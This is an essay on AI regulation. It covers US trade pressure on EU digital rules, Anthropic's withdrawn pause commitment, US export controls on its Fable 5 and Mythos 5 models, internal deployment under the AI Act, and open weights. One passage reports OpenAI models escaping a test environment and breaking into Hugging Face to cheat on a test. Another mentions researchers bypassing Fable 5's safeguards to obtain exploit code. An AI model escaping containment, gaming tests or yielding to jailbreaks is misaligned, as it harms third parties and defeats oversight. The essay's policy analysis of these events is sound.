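The Trump administration made foreign digital rules a trade issue within weeks of taking office. In *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), the White House announced that it would consider tariffs in response to taxes, fines and policies that foreign governments impose on American companies. In July 2025 Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland, under which the United States would charge a 15 percent tariff on EU goods and the EU would drop its duties on American industrial goods. Soon afterwards, Kroet reported, Trump threatened further tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules harm American technology companies.

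His main tool since then has been Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate potentially unfair foreign practices and respond with tariffs. The law became more important after the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs of 2025.

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in its search engine and app store. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, replied that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump said the United States would "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation and expected to impose a substantial tariff. *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026) reports that Trump listed fines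 on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon.

The announcement therefore concerned competition rules and fines. Greer's statement did not mention the AI Act. Lawmakers who had asked Trump for an investigation a few days earlier objected to the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

Little seems to have come of the threat. The Commission offered talks to calm the dispute (Euronews, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026), and USTR does not appear to have formally opened the investigation by early December. Trump made the same threat in September 2025 over an earlier Google fine (The Washington Times, 2025). Corlin (2026), in *One year on, is the Turnberry deal already at risk?*, writes that Europeans often no longer react to such threats. But USTR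 can carry them out. It investigated Brazil's digital trade and payment practices, among other things, from July 2025 to June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*).

The table shows how many other trade disputes were under way at the same time.

| When | American step | What Washington objected to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Trump threatens a Section 301 investigation of the EU | A fine on Google's advertising business |
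| December 2025 | USTR threatens fees or restrictions on European service companies | EU lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives |
| March 2026 | USTR opens investigations of 16 economies, including the EU | Excess factory capacity |
| 24 July 2026 | A 10 percent tariff takes effect on EU goods | Alleged failure to ban goods made with forced labour |
| 24 July 2026 | Trump announces a Section 301 investigation of the EU | Fines on American technology companies |
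| August 2026 | The US ambassador demands changes to two EU laws | Environmental and human rights standards for supply chains |
| November 2026 | USTR proposes tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU | Excess factory capacity |

The tariffs proposed in November 2026 come from the manufacturing investigation that USTR (2026) opened on 11 March, four months before the Google fine. They are not the promised retaliation over technology, and nothing links them to the AI Act. They also target Japan, Switzerland and Bangladesh. In *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*, Stan (2026) reports that the tariffs need a public hearing and may not take effect until January.

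Washington has objected to the frontier rules more directly, though less loudly. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice, but the Commission published the Code that July. Retaliation could also hit Europe's own AI industry, since the companies USTR named in December 2025 included the French model developer Mistral, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*.

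Trade pressure may still have influenced the EU's decision to loosen other digital rules. According to The Next Web, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, believes American pressure partly shaped the Digital Omnibus, the package on data rules that the Commission proposed alongside the AI omnibus. In December 2025 European officials answered American complaints by saying they were only applying existing rules and had begun to delay or ease upcoming ones, according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). But European companies wanted the same changes, so we can't tell from the timing which pressure mattered more.

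The dispute over supply-chain laws suggests that European companies had more influence than Washington. The EU had narrowed those laws under pressure from businesses before the American ambassador demanded further cuts, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). Because the concession did not satisfy Washington, the EU has less reason to offer another.

### Enforcement and new duties

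The Commission's powers over AI model developers began in August 2026, nine days after Trump's announcement. It sent formal questions that same month and has since pressed OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, about their safety incidents. This is good evidence that general American threats over digital rules did not stop enforcement of the AI Act. It is weaker evidence of how the Commission would respond to a threat aimed at the Act itself.

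American states kept adding AI requirements after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. In Congress, the main bills have become stricter since the November election. Broader AI laws have fared worse, as in Europe. Colorado, for example, passed a law on high-risk uses in 2024 and postponed it in 2025.

Governments that fear strict rules will put them at a disadvantage usually seek an international agreement, and some leaders now want one on AI. The EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping that the midterm elections have weakened Trump's opposition, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the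 United Nations. She argues that incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

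These calls suggest that leaders want to avoid a race, but they are easy to make. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. If other governments reason the same way, each could wait for an agreement that never arrives, with much the same result as a race to the bottom.

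### How much can tariffs achieve?

In the older disputes, Europe rarely repealed a rule after losing at the WTO, but foreign pressure sometimes changed a draft or a rule that had just taken effect. Other governments have already given way on digital policy. Canada cancelled its tax on digital services in June 2025, hours before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. According to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, South Korea promised in its trade deal that American companies would not face discrimination in digital services policy.

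The EU depends less on the American market than Canada does. About a fifth of the goods the EU exports outside the bloc go to the United States, compared with about three quarters of Canada's exports. Corlin reports that the Commission can also respond by suspending the EU's tariff cuts if American tariffs exceed 15 percent or if the United States discriminates against EU companies. When Washington imposed the 10 percent forced-labour tariff in July, the Commission rejected the accusation but accepted the tariff because it was below the 15 percent ceiling.

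But Washington can now threaten far more trade than it did over beef. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, so raising tariffs on all of them by one percentage point would add about €5 billion a year in duties. That is more than eight times the largest possible fine on an AI developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Fining one developer could therefore cost European exporters many times the fine, even if American importers absorbed much of the tariff.

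Some people in Washington want to make that trade-off explicit. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) lists luxury goods and vehicles. ITIF, whose funders include large technology companies, was writing about the Digital Markets Act, but the US government could use the same method against the AI Act.

Trade negotiations could also increase the pressure. According to *Turnberry enters year two as EU-US trade talks move beyond tariffs* (Kroet and Pandiello, 2026), the EU wants lower American tariffs on €150 billion of exports in the next phase, while Washington will probably ask for changes to EU technology rules. Repeal is unlikely, because changing the AI Act would require agreement between most member states and the European Parliament, and the model duties survived the omnibus even though European companies also wanted them delayed.

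Quiet concessions in enforcement are more likely, because the Commission can make them without new legislation. It could delay investigations, impose smaller fines or read the research exemption broadly. In September 2025, according to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, delayed a fine on Google's advertising business because he was worried about American tariffs. The Commission imposed it a few days later. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether trade officials had reduced a fine or the Commission had always meant it to be small.

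### When developers drop their own promises

Developers can weaken safety without any change in the law. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 it withdrew that unilateral commitment, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company alone could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

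In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

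Anthropic is probably right that its rivals would have kept going. But a promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and competition is the most predictable difficulty. A company that withdraws the promise because others have not made it gives outsiders good reason to doubt its remaining promises. Anthropic did restrict the release of Mythos two months later, so the change did not end its caution entirely. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

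In California, a developer can loosen its own legal duties to keep up with rivals, without any vote by legislators, because SB 53 lets a company revise the framework it must follow if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic's argument also supports binding rules, since a company that paused would not fall behind if the law required its rivals to pause too. No current law in Europe or the American states sets out when developers must stop training.

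### The fear of losing to China

Rivalry with China gives governments a reason to loosen AI rules that they did not have when regulating crops, chemicals or personal data. American farmers lost money when Europe refused their maize, but foreign crops did not raise the national security fears that many American politicians have about Chinese AI. Trump argued in his December 2025 order that state laws could slow American companies in a race with foreign adversaries. Such fears can lead a government to weaken its rules even if no developer threatens to leave and no trading partner threatens tariffs.

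American critics of the EU also argue that its digital rules are more lenient toward Chinese companies. Trump has said that foreign digital rules "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies", according to ITIF. The lawmakers who wrote to him in July complained that the Digital Markets Act covers Apple, Meta and Amazon but not the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress, according to Euronext. "Complete pass" is an exaggeration, because the Act also covers ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Ireland has fined TikTok under the GDPR. But the complaint could become more convincing for frontier AI. Three leading Chinese developers have not signed the Code of Practice, and the Commission's best-known inquiries concern two American companies. If the Commission never pursues a Chinese developer, Washington will have a stronger case that the AI Act discriminates.

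Another weakness in the argument from rivalry is that China restricts its own developers. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register generative AI services before offering them to the public, while neither the EU nor the United States requires approval at that stage. These checks focus largely on political content, so they may do little to prevent catastrophic accidents, but they still take time.

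How much a safety rule could help China depends on the rule. Testing a model costs little compared with training it, so removing a testing requirement would speed up American developers very little. A licence before release, or a limit on how fast capabilities grow, could delay them by months, which makes the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills more vulnerable to this objection than the state laws. Rules on protecting model weights could help the United States stay ahead, because they make it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model.

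## What is new about frontier AI compared with crops, chemicals and personal data?

In the older disputes, exporters wanted European customers, and the US government helped them get access to the European market. Most of the harm that regulators feared came from goods on sale, which officials could find and stop. Those goods also changed slowly enough for legislators to keep up. Frontier AI sometimes departs from each of these patterns, which weakens some of the lessons from crops, chemicals and privacy and strengthens a few others.

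### When the seller's government withholds the product

The United States sued over GM crops, lobbied against REACH and made three agreements to keep European data flowing to American companies. In June 2026 it instead barred foreigners from an American product.

Since April, Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair software flaws under Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

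On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

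The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also said that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but other researchers can check this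 claim.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Users of Fable 5 send questions and get answers, but never receive the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote access to software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, then applied it to every foreigner. The government's best reply is that a rival can question a model a huge number of times and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never settle the question.

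Bradford's theory assumes that the seller wants to sell and is allowed to. If Washington forbids the sale, the profit from the European market (P) falls to zero and the threat of losing that market has no force. A developer's own caution can have the same result. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* questions whether the EU had any authority over Mythos while Anthropic withheld it from Europe. In May the company declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice, and the Commission said it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was due to be the first EU body to receive access.

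A few American companies make most of the leading models, so one government can cut off much of the world's supply. The French AI and Digital Council called the June suspension a "kill switch" that had become real. At a July hearing, members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about Europe's dependence on American models. This dependence could make the Commission more cautious about enforcing its rules, though its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic since August suggest that it has not stopped enforcing them.

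The same events support Bradford's argument about non-divisibility. The American order applied only to foreigners, yet Americans lost access to the models too. The filter that followed applied to users everywhere, including Europeans. A rule made in Washington therefore changed a product worldwide, through the mechanism Bradford describes for EU rules.

How much this weakens the EU's influence depends on how often governments and developers hold models back. The public version of the model was unavailable for less than three weeks, and GovAI found no delayed or withheld public releases in early 2026. Other restrictions have lasted longer. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary the White House's review scheme is when export controls can follow. In September Anthropic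 made Fable 5.1 available to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If this becomes normal practice, the EU's market will give it much less influence over versions with fewer safeguards than over the safer public ones.

### Harm before any sale

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Stan, they did it to cheat on the test. The model mainly responsible was for internal research and had never been released (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Another incident, involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki, came to light about six weeks later. OpenAI reported it to the EU, although nobody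 had shown that it caused measurable harm.

Products in other industries can also cause damage before they are sold. Monsanto never sold its GM wheat, but some turned up in an Oregon field in 2013, and buyers in Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases. Those buyers could protect themselves by refusing shipments. Hugging Face had bought nothing from OpenAI, so neither it nor any government could have prevented the intrusion by refusing to buy.

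The AI Act's research exemption covers models not yet on the market, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a model's escape does not fit that definition very well.

Matteo Pistillo of the safety organisation Apollo Research makes the fullest case that the Act covers some unsold models, in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). The paper relies on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model combined with the tools and software that let it act. The Act covers a company that puts its own system into service "for own use in the Union". Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal text, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market. If engineers in Dublin use a new model as a coding assistant, the developer could therefore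 have duties for that model before selling it.

The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, borrowing REACH's distinction between scientific research and research to develop a product. Under REACH, scientific research must take place in controlled conditions and use less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a company that uses a model to build its next commercial model is doing product research, and an experiment that breaks into another company's servers is not in controlled conditions.

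The argument has gaps, and Pistillo calls the question open. A court need not use a definition from chemicals law, and the GDPR describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. Under the recital that Pistillo relies on, the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An intrusion might affect those rights, but a model that only staff in California use is not obviously in service "in the Union".

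The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. The Commission has a stronger case when the developer later sells the model, because the duties for models with systemic risk cover their whole life, including development. That could matter a great deal, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

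Frontier AI could cause harm before it is sold, which weakens the lesson that a large market can control what companies do. Rules on testing govern how companies make a product, and such rules have spread poorly in the past because a company can move the work. A developer could run its riskiest experiments in a place with no such rules and still sell the finished model in Paris. This would be harder if it wanted a single security system for all its laboratories, so a European or Californian containment rule might still spread if following it everywhere cost less than running separate systems. Detection matters even more here than it did for GM flax, because inspectors could test a shipload of flax at the port, but outsiders have no routine way of seeing what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

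### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own computers and modify it. The leading models of this kind are Chinese and about half a year behind the best American ones. A developer can stop publishing new versions, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

The closest older case is Triffid flax, which turned up in European food eight years after Canada had cancelled its registration. In both cases, withdrawing a product does not remove it, and a few surviving copies can cause trouble years later. But the comparison fails in several ways that make published weights harder to control:

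- Flax growers did not want Triffid and worked to get rid of it. People who download a model want to keep it.
- Growers could replace their seed, and the traces eventually disappeared. A copied file does not fade.
- Flax reached Europe through ports, where officials could test it. A download crosses the border unseen, and users can alter a model so much that its origin is difficult to prove.
- Canadian growers depended on European buyers. A developer that gives its weights away may earn little in Europe, as with Meta's Llama, so losing the market is a weak threat.

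The comparison with crops also exaggerates the danger in one respect. Under Europe's zero tolerance, a trace of Triffid flax could stop a ship, but a few stray copies of a weak model matter less. Regulators need to worry about published models that give attackers abilities they could not easily get elsewhere.

The AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, was wrong to tell MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. His stronger point is that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online. A recall order could remove the model from European cloud services and apps, and ordinary companies would probably comply, but it would not stop a criminal with a saved copy.

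*Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that regulators cannot verify what open developers declare, and that foreign developers face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the EU. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, outlines a more hopeful possibility, in which developers of open models gradually adopt responsible release practices to protect their reputations and market access. Moonshot and DeepSeek have not signed the Code of Practice, which supports the pessimistic view for now. The hopeful view is more plausible for Chinese companies that also sell paid services to European businesses, because they have more to lose.

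Published weights are also extremely non-divisible. Meta's licence could deny Europeans the right to use Llama but could not stop them from downloading it. If a developer makes a model safer before publishing it to satisfy Europe, the whole world gets that version, although users may later strip out some of the safeguards. If the developer ignores Europe, Europeans can still download the less safe model. The cost comparison still predicts a single worldwide version, but the strict market has lost much of its power to determine which version that is.

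Open models also reduce what Europe gains from regulating American developers, since an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may switch to a slightly older open model. The AI Act does little about such attackers. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, the Act excludes personal, non-professional use and relies on other EU laws to punish the harm. The institute adds that a country copying the Act would probably not import those other laws, leaving it with larger gaps than Europe has. Its claim that the Act does not directly cover biological and chemical weapons is too strong for frontier developers, because the Code requires signatories to assess that risk. But its warning about copying is sound and gives other legislatures another reason to write their own laws.

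### A new version every three months

Companies now replace frontier models far faster than governments have settled any of the older disputes.

| Process | Time it took |
|---|---|
| EU halts GM approvals in 1998 and resumes them in 2004 | Nearly six years |
| REACH, from adoption to the last registration deadline | More than 11 years |
| Schrems's complaint about Facebook, from filing to fine | Ten years |
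| AI Act, from adoption to enforcement of the model duties | About two years |
| Anthropic's models, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 12 weeks |

A developer that released a new version every 12 weeks would release about 25 in the time the EU took to restart GM approvals. Many would be modest updates, so the count overstates the change in risk. But most investigations take longer than 12 weeks, so by the time a regulator finds a fault in a model, the company may have already replaced it.

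Slow regulators kept new GM crop varieties out of Europe, at exporters' expense. Frontier models need no approval, so they stay on sale when regulators are slow, and the people they might harm bear any consequences. American developers therefore have less reason than maize growers did to complain about slow European regulators.

Rapid releases raise D because a company that keeps a separate European version has to repeat the work each time, which favours one version for everyone. But they also make waiting more expensive. The 20 working days that the Code recommends for outside testing would use up a third of a model's 12 weeks as the newest version, which strengthens the incentive to launch in the United States first. The Code's exception for comparably safe models should exempt many minor updates from the wait.

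Supporters of the AI Act can reply that much of it does not depend on slow legislation. The Act states broad duties and leaves the details to documents that are easier to change:

- The Commission can change the computing threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a set period, normally three months.
- It can add a smaller model to the systemic-risk category. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which should help with AI agents.
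- It can explain how it reads the law. The Commission published draft guidelines on general-purpose models in April 2025 and final ones that July, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.
- The AI Office can revise the Code with developers and outside experts.

This is a good reply to the comparison with REACH, and it gives Europe an advantage over California, where state officials can recommend new definitions but only the legislature can adopt them. Even so, the quicker routes are slow compared with the pace of model releases. The guidelines took three months, about as long as it took Anthropic to replace Fable 5, and the Code took eight months from first draft to final text. A revised Code would also bind only the companies that chose to follow it.

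None of these documents can change what the Act covers. If the courts decide that the research exemption protects a model that escapes during testing, the EU will have to amend the Act to cover such models. It can do that fairly quickly when governments agree. The omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties went from proposal to law in less than nine months, but agreeing to add duties would be harder than agreeing to postpone them.

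The export directive came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so a government can keep pace with AI if it is willing to act by letter. The directive had no interagency review, and a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that it did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). But it gave other developers no standard to follow and foreign legislatures no text to copy. Anthropic, which supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, objected that the order lacked a fair and transparent process. Rules that companies can plan around take longer to write, and most of the strict rules that spread in the past were of that kind.
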